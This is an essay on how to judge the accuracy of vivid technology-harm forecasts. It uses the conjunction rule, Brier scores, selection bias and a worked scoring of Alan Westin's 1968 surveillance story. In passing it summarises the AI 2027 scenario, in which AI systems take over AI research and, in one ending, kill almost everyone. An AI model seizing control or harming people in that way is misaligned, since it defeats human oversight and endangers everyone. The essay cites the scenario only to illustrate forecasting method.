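# How accurate vivid forecasts of technology harm have been

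## What a vivid harm forecast is, and what it means for one to be accurate

In an October 4, 2018 speech, *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, US Vice President Mike Pence warned that China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", the "Social Credit Score", in place by 2020. China does have a social credit system, but in *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee describes it as fragmented and concerned mainly with businesses, and writes that the score "simply does not exist".

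Pence's warning is one of many forecasts that describe harm from a technology through a detailed story. Writers and officials have told such stories about television, the internet, social media, surveillance systems and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A vivid narrative forecast predicts the future through a concrete story, with people, places, events or dates. The more concrete the story, the more vivid the forecast. "Computers will erode privacy" is barely vivid, while a story in which an insurer drops a named clerk one Tuesday in March after buying her shopping records is very vivid. Such details make a warning easier to picture and remember, but any of them can turn out to be wrong.

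### Forecasts, scenarios and fiction

A plain forecast has an event, a date and a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain in Boston tomorrow. Many forecasts lack one of these. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, distinguishes probabilistic forecasts from deterministic ones, which give a single value such as tomorrow's rainfall, and from worded ones, such as a written five-day outlook. Warnings about technology mostly resemble the written outlook. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, predicted in an interview that AI agents would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His prediction gives an event and a rough date but no probability.

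A planning scenario describes one possible future among several, with no stated likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguished scenarios from forecasts in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), where forecasts "indicate outcomes considered most likely" and scenarios are "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". The panel kept the distinction in its 2022 glossary, which Disaster Risk Gateway's *Scenario* reproduces. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a good example of a scenario set. It varies the speed of AI progress and the number of actors who control it to produce five stories with two endings each, so that policymakers can test a policy against a range of futures. The set would not be inaccurate just because nine of the ten endings never happened.

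A novel or a satire does not commit its author to any claim about what will happen. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, but Swift was not predicting that they would, so the essay is not a failed forecast.

These forms differ in how far the author commits to the events happening, and readers can easily miss the difference because all of them can be equally vivid. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, is written as a memo from June 2028 about an economy that AI layoffs have wrecked. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini published it on a Sunday in February 2026, and the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points the next day. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, named the memo as the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know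 What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) blamed the memo only in part and called it "a self-published work of fiction". Book and Film Globe's *The Sci Fi Short Story That Rocked Wall Street* placed it in the tradition of H. G. Wells and Swift. If DePorre is right about the selling, investors reacted to the scenario much as they would have reacted to a forecast, despite the disclaimer.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, counts as a forecast under the IPCC's distinction. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, become far more capable than people and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo, its lead author, told Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, that it was a "scenario forecast", meaning one of many possible futures but the one its authors thought most likely. That is a claim about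 likelihood, so it is fair to check the story against events.

The AI Futures Project is more confident in some parts of the story than others. Its role-playing exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, which its *About Us* page describes as the last point that feels to the team anywhere close to a robust prediction. In its next large story, *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. The group presents this story as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would not count as a wrong forecast if governments ignored the advice.

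### What each added detail costs

The conjunction rule is the basic law of detailed forecasts: the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of A alone. Let A be "a government puts every resident's fines and debts into one national register by 2035", and suppose an analyst gives it 60 percent. Let B be "the government bars people with bad records from trains by 2035". The analyst thinks that if A happens, B has a 30 percent chance. The probability of the pair is then

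P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The remaining 42 points of A's probability belong to futures in which the register exists and everybody still rides the train. Even if the analyst thought B was certain to follow from A, the pair's probability would be only 60 percent, because every future that contains both events also contains A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the two events are independent. People in their experiments often judged a detailed combination more probable than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

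A story as a whole can be no more probable than its least probable detail. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He and his co-authors had to choose which goals their fictional AIs would end up with, and he recalled that they gave their choice perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. By their own estimate, the story of the AIs' takeover, taken literally, had at most that chance of coming true, even before considering its other details. Lifland argues that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis is worth having even when it is unlikely, because it gives other people something definite to dispute.

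Choosing the most likely option at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month that some extraordinary event happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave such events out every month, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A story without one is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the writer does include an extraordinary event, it will almost certainly be the wrong one, and Lifland expects critics to focus on it.

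### Right in direction, wrong in detail

A long story by a well-informed author will therefore be wrong somewhere, and probably in many places, even if the author has understood where things are heading. Lifland says that in writing *AI 2027*, the authors tried to give what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as when the change would come and how involved governments would be, and then filled in details they knew were improbable.

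Some details in a vivid forecast are hardly claims. In the Citrini memo, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The fact that she does not exist should not count against the memo's accuracy. The memo says she matters less than what happens when several hundred thousand people share her fate, and that larger claim can turn out true or false.

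People use "accurate" in two senses. A forecast is directionally accurate if the world moved the way the author described, and literally accurate if the stated things happened in the stated form and by the stated date. The blogger Scott Alexander uses both senses within two sentences of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in a 2021 essay describing the next five years of AI, then corrects himself to "not literally all" and discusses the misses.

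Knowing the direction of a harm is enough for someone deciding whether to worry about a technology, but someone drafting a law also needs the details, because a remedy for the wrong mechanism may do nothing. Brussee makes a similar point about China, where the surveillance is real. He thinks that foreign alarm about a largely fictional score draws attention away from the people the surveillance harms. The score was still mostly absent in late 2026, when IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported a Chinese study's finding that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour.

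The directional sense is too easy to satisfy. "Surveillance will grow" was a safe prediction in 2018 and would have been in most earlier years. The literal sense is too strict because, by the conjunction rule, a long story is very unlikely to be true in every detail.

The literal sense of accuracy is stricter than it looks when a forecast includes dates. *AI 2027* sets its burst of AI self-improvement in 2027 because that was lead author Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought likeliest. Alexander explains that by publication Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the burst had an even chance of happening, had already slipped to 2028. If the burst came in 2028, it would match his median, but the date in the story would still be wrong.

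### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasters state probabilities, their accuracy can be tested more exactly by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen 30 percent of the time.

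The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who set it out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. (Brier himself added up the gaps for the event and for its absence, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those in common use today.)

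Suppose a story contains five claims and two come true. One forecaster gave each claim a 90 percent chance, and another gave each a 40 percent chance.

| | Each claim at 90% | Each claim at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Two true claims | 2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 | 2 × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72 |
| Three false claims | 3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 2.43 | 3 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.48 |
| Sum | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| Brier score (sum ÷ 5) | 0.49 | 0.24 |

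The two forecasters made the same claims, and the same ones came true, yet one scored about twice as badly as the other. When a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every claim, and a share *f* of the claims comes true, the score equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). With *f* at 0.4, the second term is 0.24 for both forecasters. The first term penalizes poor calibration, and it accounts for the entire difference between them because it is zero for the cautious forecaster and 0.25 for the confident one.

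The cautious forecaster's score of 0.24, though, is only slightly better than the score for giving every claim 50 percent, because giving every claim 40 percent doesn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Someone who had given 80 percent to the two claims that came true and 10 percent to the other three would have scored 0.022.

Five claims from one story are also weaker evidence than five separate forecasts. If the claims were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of coming true, two or fewer would come true less than 1 percent of the time, so a forecaster who gave those odds and got that result would look overconfident. But claims in a story depend on one another, so a single mistake about an early event can make all five wrong.

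Most historical warnings state no probability. Pence gave none, and because he said only that China's rulers "aim to implement" the system, people can also disagree about what event he was forecasting. Meteorologists have long objected to forecasts that leave out uncertainty. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Allan Murphy's 1993 complaint that forecasters who ignore uncertainty generally cause the largest possible loss in a forecast's quality and value.

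Old warnings that state no probability provide no *p* for the Brier formula, so nobody can compute their calibration directly. A checker can still calculate the share of claims that came true, here two out of five. That share is as consistent with a score of 0.49 as with a score of 0.24, and a checker cannot tell from it whether the author was overconfident. A reader could treat a confident tone as 90 percent, but the resulting score would partly measure the reader's guess. *AI 2027* is unusual among vivid stories because it includes numerical forecasts, in a panel beside the text and in its appendices.

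### The four components of a harm claim

To calculate the share of a story that came true, we divide it into claims, which are statements that can each prove true or false by themselves. Claims in stories of technological harm are of four kinds, and the Citrini memo has clear examples of each.

| Component | What the claim is about | Example from the Citrini memo |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the technology can do | In late 2025 a competent developer with AI coding tools can copy the core of a mid-sized software product in weeks |
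| Use | How widely people use it | By March 2027 the median American gets through 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) a day |
| Mechanism | How it causes harm | Firms lay off staff and spend the savings on AI; the laid-off workers buy less; firms under pressure cut again |
| Size | How large the harm is | In June 2028 US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its peak |

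A forecast can be right on some of the four and wrong on others. A technology may work but spread slowly, which is why CFG lists its assumptions about capability and adoption separately. In its "Plateau" story, AI does narrow jobs well, but firms take years to fit it into complicated work. The memo would be right about size but wrong about mechanism if an ordinary recession, with AI playing no part, pushed American unemployment past 10 percent by mid-2028.

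## Choosing which forecasts to score

The share of forecasts found to have come true depends on which ones a checker picks. Tait (2016), in *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet*, began with the physicist Clifford Stoll's 1995 claim in Newsweek that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Mental Floss instead collected 29 "prescient" quotes from 1996, including a Chicago Tribune warning that universities were "hot zones for potential Internet junkies" because students got free access. Depending on which list they read, someone could conclude that people in the mid-1990s had no idea what was coming or that they foresaw it, even if every quote in both lists were accurate.

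Selection bias arises when a case's chance of being included in a collection depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose a technology has attracted 100 well-known warnings, of which 40 came true. A writer collecting false alarms might take 20 of the 60 failures and find that none came true, while a writer collecting ignored warnings that proved right might take 20 of the 40 successes and find that all did. Neither would get closer to the true rate of 40 percent by adding more cases of the same kind.

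A collection of forecasts can be biased toward failures even if the collector has no agenda. Failed warnings are often funny, so people retell them, while a warning that came true can soon seem obvious. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings came true, and people remember 60 percent of the failures but only 20 percent of the successes. A fair-minded collector who writes down every remembered warning will have 36 failures and 8 successes, a success rate of 18 percent instead of 40 percent.

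### Warnings as panics

*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) argues that people habitually exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Adam Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially to young people's use of it. Technopanics rely mainly on threat inflation, a term from foreign policy studies for when elites raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

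Thierer traces panics to parents' fear of what their children use, nostalgia, the demand for bad news, and some companies and nonprofits that make money by selling remedies. People also tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

Thierer's clearest cases are business deals, because their outcomes are easy to check. When the internet company AOL and the media group Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, the columnist Norman Solomon wrote of "new totalitarianisms". By January 2003 the merged company's losses had reached $99 billion, and that September it dropped AOL from its name. In 2003 the campaigner Jeff Chester warned that Rupert Murdoch would use the satellite broadcaster DirecTV as a "Digital Death Star" to force his programs on cable companies. Murdoch's News Corp. agreed to give up its stake three years later.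 Thierer complains that reporters covered the end of such deals without going back to the predictions, so the critics faced no consequences for being wrong.

These warnings did fail, but Thierer's cases cannot show how often warnings fail, because threat inflation by definition covers only exaggerated threats and so excludes warnings that proved right. He also counts the alarm over radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that identify objects by radio, as exaggerated. He says that panic had largely passed by the late 2000s, but people can stop worrying about a harm even if it occurs.

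That distinction is central to Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. Amy Orben, a psychologist, begins with the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A society becomes worried about a new technology.
2. Politicians take up the worry and hand the search for answers to scientists.
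3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Their answers come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and the cycle restarts.

Orben found that people stopped worrying about radio, comic books, television and video games even though the evidence had not settled whether the worries were justified. On her account, a faded panic is usually a forecast that nobody finished checking, so it would be a mistake to mark it wrong just because it faded. She does not advise waiting for proof either, citing David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive.

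*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) extends the panic argument to AI. It cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared technologies from early portable cameras to drones and then came to accept them, and suggests that some current worries about AI may subside similarly. They may, but the cycle again describes only fears that ended in acceptance.

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, offer a psychological reason why worry shifts from one technology to the next. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were contributing to a decline in today's youth. Of the respondents, 72.9 percent blamed social media, 31 percent television, 5.3 percent radio and 2.1 percent reading novels. They also marked which items they had experienced while growing up, and on average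 they were 56 percent more likely to blame an item they had not grown up with. In an earlier draft, Protzko and Schooler report that 17 percent of those who grew up without heavy metal called it corrupting, against 10 percent of those who grew up with it.

The survey has weaknesses. Respondents were told that children appeared to be in decline and were asked only for the causes. The estimated effect of personal experience fell from 0.09 to 0.04 once the model allowed for differences in how much each item worried people overall. People who chose heavy metal as teenagers probably differed in other ways from those who did not.

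Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any of the 24 items does harm. Unfamiliarity would lead people to fear a technology whether or not it was harmful. Their result also suggests a possible bias in scoring old forecasts. If people judge what they grew up with more leniently, a scorer raised on television may find the warnings about television sillier than they were.

### Warnings that came true

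The blogger algon33 argues the opposite in *The doomers were right*, a reply to people who dismiss fears about AI by listing the things earlier generations feared. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did this when he compared AI doom to old fears about coffee. In algon33's view, many of the old fears were correct, since machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee shops bred revolutionaries, and books weakened the habit of memorizing long poems. algon33 also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

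The essay gives no evidence for these claims, and the one about reading is open to dispute. Its examples are warnings that people mock, but algon33 invented the mocker and so still chose the examples, which is the usual fault of a list of prophets.

algon33 also concedes that the old doomers got many details wrong, and that books and looms were worth having on balance. People predicted that coffee shops would "destroy society" when the accurate forecast would have been that they would produce rebels. Of the four components, algon33 thinks the doomers got the mechanism right and the size wrong.

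The choice of forecasts explains only part of this disagreement. Both sides cite Socrates' warning that writing would make learners forgetful. Protzko and Schooler use it as an example of a complaint that hardly anyone makes today, while algon33 uses it as an example of a prediction that came true. Both can be right, because Protzko and Schooler are asking whether people still worry and algon33 is asking whether memories changed. So two people scoring the same list of forecasts could reach opposite verdicts unless they agreed on which question to score.

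### Collections that ignore the outcome

A fairer collection selects predictions by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out, and the safest way to do this is to fix the list before the outcomes are known. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) revisits a Pew poll in which 64 percent of Americans expected a terrorist attack on the United States within 50 years and 41 percent expected more countries to have dictators by 2050. The pollsters could not have chosen their questions based on what later happened, although Axios could still choose which ones to revisit. However, the poll is not mainly about technology, and it collected yes-or-no answers from the public rather than stories.

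Researchers can also select forecasts at the end, once they know the outcomes. Elon University in North Carolina and the Pew Research Center began surveying experts about the internet's future in 2004, and four of the surveys asked about life in 2020. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) checked eight trends from the answers, which the researchers chose when they could already see how 2020 had gone.

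Other researchers have gathered old predictions systematically. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 predictions from the press of 1993–95, partly by searching a news database for "Internet" alongside words such as "predict" and "forecast". A keyword search cannot favor predictions that came true. They followed the example of the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had assembled 186 predictions about the telephone. They also included Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital* because the press often mentioned it. They declined to grade any predictions because they judged that the wording of most made them impossible to measure.

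Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is much larger, with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from Elon and Pew. According to Elon, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s, then eight months searching for those names in books, periodicals, newspaper databases and search engines. They kept every prediction they found, whoever had made it, as long as it was clearly dated between January 1, 1990 and December 31, 1995. The material came from nearly 500 publications. The team did not mark the predictions as right or wrong because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them.

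This is a far better starting point than a list of glaring mistakes, but hindsight could still have biased the choice of the 200 names. The team chose them in 2003, when someone who had been badly wrong in 1992 might no longer have looked like a personality of the period. The team also says that Negroponte and Bill Gates are slightly over-represented, because both wrote books of predictions.

Finding what share of the predictions concerned harm would require reading all 4,200. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists eight topics and dozens of subtopics, including "Viruses/Worms", "Social Withdrawal/Addiction" and "Privacy/Surveillance", but no field that separates warnings from hopes. Each statement was also filed under only one heading, so a warning about lost jobs could sit under "Employment" beside a hopeful forecast of new ones.

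Warnings were probably a minority. The closest available evidence is from Anderson (2005), who writes in *Imagining the Internet* that "the majority of the voices" favored the new technologies, although even supporters saw faults. Thierer, who searched for expressions of fear, wrote that pessimism dominates discussion of the internet. He was writing about a later period, but some of the difference may come from how the two writers collected their material.

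Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans had predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves, so scoring both kinds of forecast together could make the warnings look more accurate than they were. Studies of futurists' track records also have to choose a sample. Bryce Space and Technology, for instance, took 769 forecasts from 17 documents that its client had chosen.

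### Warnings that nobody heeded

Even a wide search will miss people the press ignored. Karpf, Jackson and Miller discussed failed predictions in a conversation for the Social Science Research Council, a US research organization. Sarah Jackson, a communication scholar, said that digital optimists and pessimists both tend to be wrong because they neglect politics, economics, culture and the variety of human behavior. She recalled a pessimistic 2010 article by Malcolm Gladwell that the Arab Spring undermined five months later. Western optimists then credited the uprisings to the internet and overlooked decades of local organizing.

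David Karpf, who studies media and politics, thinks forecasters go wrong mainly by ignoring how people in power will respond to a technology and how the need to make money will distort it. He blames the genre of popular technology prediction, which he says leaves no room for these questions.

Jackson added that some people had asked them anyway. She said that feminists, especially women of color, were writing about trolling and fake accounts on Twitter at least five years before the conversation, and that those who raised such doubts "were treated like spoilsports". If she is right, some of the best warnings had little influence, and a collection of famous warnings will leave them out.

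### Which warnings qualify

The warnings scored in the cases that follow meet four conditions:

1. The author published the warning before the outcome was known.
2. It contains claims concrete enough for a checker to mark.
3. It was influential in its day.
4. The author meant it as a warning about the real world.

The second condition excludes much famous rhetoric. Thierer quotes the phrase "privacy Chernobyl", but nobody could say which event would make it true. Many warnings combine statements that meet the condition with statements that don't. In a 1995 essay that Elon University quotes, the writer Justin Hall predicted that people would receive more personalized mail from products than from other people, and that "we will end up hating the Internet, and ourselves". Someone could count the mail, but it would be much harder to judge whether people had come to hate the Internet and themselves.

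Influence has to mean influence when the forecast was made, as shown by sales, press coverage, official hearings or new laws. Judging by later fame would reintroduce hindsight, since people may remember a warning only because it was spectacularly right or wrong. But requiring influence excludes the ignored critics Jackson described. It also favors warnings that may have prompted people to prevent the harm, which would make a sound warning look false.

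The totals exclude novels because they are not forecasts, even when readers have counted the hits, as they have with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. When someone uses a novel to say what they really expect, as Mike Pence did in calling China's plans Orwellian, that statement can be scored. A prediction that a novelist makes in an interview or essay can be scored too.

The cases are not a random sample. There is no complete list of technology warnings to draw from, and anyone choosing in 2026 already knows how most of the older stories turned out. The four conditions limit the influence of that knowledge but don't remove it, since "influential" and "concrete enough" both leave room for judgment. Even if half the claims in these cases came true, the next warning about a new technology would not necessarily have an even chance of being right. Comparisons within a story, such as whether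 its author predicted what the technology could do more accurately than how much harm it would cause, depend less on which stories were chosen.

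## Turning a story into claims that can be marked

In 1997 a reviewer named Rye judged the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate. A blogger reviewed the same predictions in *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions* and found them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate". Marking predictions by a fixed procedure still requires judgment, but it shows where the judgment was made, so that others can dispute it.

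### The procedure

1. Copy out every statement about the future, with the sentences around it.
2. Split compound sentences into separate claims.
3. Write down what would make each claim true, and by what date.
4. Sort the claims by component: capability, use, mechanism or size.
5. Mark how difficult each claim was on the day the author wrote it.
6. Mark whether each claim was correct at the forecast's own date, and again today.
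7. Give the claims, criteria and evidence, without the marks, to a second person, who marks them blind.

A prediction's meaning can change when it is read without the sentences around it. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so the line looks correct on its own. But Arb Research, a consultancy that scored Heinlein's predictions in 2022, marked it wrong. Heinlein had just described a couple talking about a frail aunt who lives on the Moon, so Arb took him to mean travel for ordinary people.

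The marker should settle the third step before looking at any evidence, because a loose criterion is easy to adjust until it fits what happened. If the author gave no date, the marker has to supply one. Arb generally gave undated predictions the average time span of the same author's dated ones. This is crude, but it prevents forecasts from staying open forever.

Markers similarly rate how hard a claim was to predict before they check whether it was correct, because things that happened look obvious afterwards. The best protection against this is evidence from when the forecast was written, such as newspapers and official reports.

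The second marker catches interpretations that the first made without noticing. Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this correct, then changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected that Heinlein had meant one central computer actively steering every plane. The reader thought the prediction was clearly wrong. Arb had offered critics five dollars for each entry they got changed.

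### Two scales from a study of science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb's study to get a track record for people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction. It gathered about a third of it, in 475 files, and extracted predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand.

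Arb's correctness scale has three marks. A claim gets 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. A claim that the evidence does not yet decide is unsettled and gets no mark. The difficulty scale has five:

| Difficulty mark | Meaning when the author wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most people already knew it |
| 2 | Most experts expected it |
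| 3 | A guess, but in line with existing trends |
| 4 | Beyond what the trends suggested, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Real foresight, since no trend pointed that way |

Heinlein's record shows why the second scale is needed. Arb could judge 60 of his predictions right or wrong, and 19 were right, compared with 23 of 52 for Asimov. Among predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right and Asimov 10 of 21. Several of Heinlein's successes were easy claims, such as the impossibility of time travel.

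Asimov was right on 11 of 15 predictions about what technology could do, but on 12 of the other 37, which were about how it would interact with the economy or culture. That fits Wise's finding that Americans had foreseen technologies better than their effects. A harm story contains both kinds of claim, so a single total can hide a large difference in accuracy between them.

Those hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. Asimov had 14 of them, and including them in the total lowers his share of clear hits from 44 percent to 35 percent. Adding up the 0s, 1s and 2s avoids this problem, because a near miss counts as half a hit.

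The difficulty mark is the more subjective of the two, because it requires a guess about what informed people believed decades ago. For example, Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth. Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty mark to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

### Roger Smith's day in 1975

In May 1968 the newspaper article *Americans on File* credited Alan Westin, a Columbia University professor, with the most important study of privacy to date. That year Westin published a warning in Playboy, "The Snooping Machine", which follows a typical citizen, Roger M. Smith, through a day in 1975. Gizmodo's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government’s “Snooping Machine” Watches Us All* quotes its central passages.

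Roger drives to work on a turnpike. At the toll gate a television camera scans his license plate and sends the number to a computer that holds lists of wanted people, stolen cars and traffic-ticket violators. If the number is on a list, police 100 yards ahead know before he reaches them. He puts his thumb in front of a scanner and speaks his name and national identity number into a microphone. He will do this all day, because it has replaced cash. Every significant movement and transaction goes into a permanent computer record. Four master files cover each American: education, employment, finances and a "national citizenship file" that combines federal, state and local records.

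Some of Westin's lines are excluded at the first step. He warned of a society that could make Orwell's Oceania "almost look like a haven of privacy", but no event could settle whether that came true. He also wrote that one reel of tape could hold about 20 typed pages on every American, but he was describing what a new laser memory system made possible in 1968, not making a forecast. Roger is also excluded, because he is a device for telling the story.

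Six claims remain. The first three are about use: plate-reading cameras at toll gates, payment by thumb and voice, and the end of cash for all but small purchases. The other three are about mechanism, the records and files that would give officials power over Roger. None of the six is about the size of the harm. I split the four files into two claims, one for the files on schooling, work and money and one for the government dossier, because either could exist without the other.

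The plate cameras were less of a leap in the 1960s than they seem now. Jones, in *Fighting Crime With Science*, described a New York test in June 1966. Police in a patrol car at a bridge radioed license numbers to a computer at headquarters, which reported back before the driver had reached the other side. flyingpenguin's *$180K Grant in 1966* traces a grant of that year to automate the reading of plates in New York. Office of Justice Programs' *Computer aided operations* lists a 1967 report on the first phase of such a scanner, and Keenan and Kerin examined its value in *Socio-Economic Valuation Study for Automatic License Plate Scanning System*. Westin was extending a project already under way, so the difficulty is 3.

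The end of cash gets a 2 because computer specialists were already discussing a "cashless and checkless society" in the late 1960s. The pairing of thumbprint and voiceprint gets a 4 because it is unusually detailed. The files and the permanent record each get a 3 because people had already voiced fears about them in public. The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History* reports that in 1966 the Bureau of the Budget was trying to create a National Data Center to pool federal records, and that the backlash was fierce. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) quotes a 1967 warning that a central computer could "lay bare our finances, our associations" to government inquisitors.

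Little of Roger's day had come true by 1975. Conroy (1971) reported in *Los Angeles Automates Its Want/Warrant System* that by 1970 police in Los Angeles County could search computer files of wanted persons and stolen vehicles within seconds. But toll-gate cameras were not routinely feeding such files. Reason's *Let Your Fingers Do the Talking* dates the founding of the fingerprint-scanner firm Fingermatrix to 1976 and its working scanner to 1980. Congress had passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015) describes as a watershed.

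The plate claim has since come true almost exactly. In a four-month test on the Ohio Turnpike in 2004, plate readers led the Highway Patrol to 23 suspects and 24 stolen vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotting Car Thieves in Blink of a Digital Eye*. *NYPD, MTA crack down on fake and altered plates & ghost cars* (Denis, 2025) describes officers waiting at New York's bridges and tunnels for drivers who use false plates to dodge tolls.

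| Claim | Difficulty in 1968 | Mark for 1975 | Mark for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras at toll gates read plates and check them against police lists | 3 | 0: police had the lists, but no routine camera checks | 2: plate readers do this on toll roads |
| Thumbprint, voiceprint and identity number replace cash | 4 | 0: no working payment system of this kind | 1: many people approve phone payments with a finger or face, but shops do not ask for a voiceprint and national number |
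| Cash survives only for pocket change | 2 | 0: cash was in everyday use | 1: mostly small payments, but not only those |
| A central, permanent record holds every significant movement and transaction | 3 | 0: cash purchases left no such trail | 1: cards, phones and toll tags leave trails, but across many separate systems |
| Three master files cover each person's schooling, work and finances | 3 | 0: schools, employers and lenders kept their own records | 1: credit bureaus hold financial files on most adults, but no equivalent covers everyone's schooling |
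| A fourth file unites federal, state and local records on each person | 3 | 0: the government had no such file | Unsettled |
| **Total** | | **0 of 12** | **6 of 10** |

The dossier claim is unsettled for 2026. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in March 2025 to share more of their records, but the public evidence does not show how complete any combined file is. If the file is complete, the total would be 8 of 12. If no such file exists, the total would be 6 of 12.

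Anyone who had planned around Westin's date would have been wrong on every claim, but someone who had read him for the general direction would have learned a good deal. That reader would still have been misled about who keeps the records, because Westin expected one central trail and private companies now hold many of the records.

### How marking goes wrong

The 6 in the last column depends heavily on the marker's judgment, because four of its five marks are 1s. Rounding them all up would give Westin 10 out of 10, and rounding them all down would give him 2.

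The claim about cash is the most tempting to mark too high. Westin wrote that money "has been eliminated except for pocket-change transactions". Americans made 14 percent of their payments in cash in 2025, and five in six cash payments were for less than $25, according to O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*. But four in five consumers had used cash in the previous 30 days, and with six cash payments a month, the average person still makes about one of $25 or more. Cash was also the most-used means of payment as late as 2016. The claim as worded is therefore a near miss and scores 1.

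A marker can also give credit for a prediction that was easy to make. Westin's toll-gate sentence includes a computer with lists of wanted persons and stolen cars. Police had such computers by 1975, so a lenient marker would give the claim a 1 for that year. But New York police had demonstrated such a computer two years before the story appeared. Only the camera was still in the future, so the mark should depend on that.

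Forecasts that come true late are harder to mark. The Ohio test came 29 years after Roger's commute. Paying by fingerprint at the till also came late and on a small scale. Rinehart (2000), in *Biometric Payment*, described a small firm in Berkeley, California, that was offering it. Toll roads used a different method to do without coins. In 1997, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart' Tolls Save Time, Boost Big Brother's Reach* described windshield tags that held the driver's license, registration and account details. If a forecast can never expire, almost anything technically possible will eventually count in its favor. A separate mark for the forecast's date keeps the delay visible.

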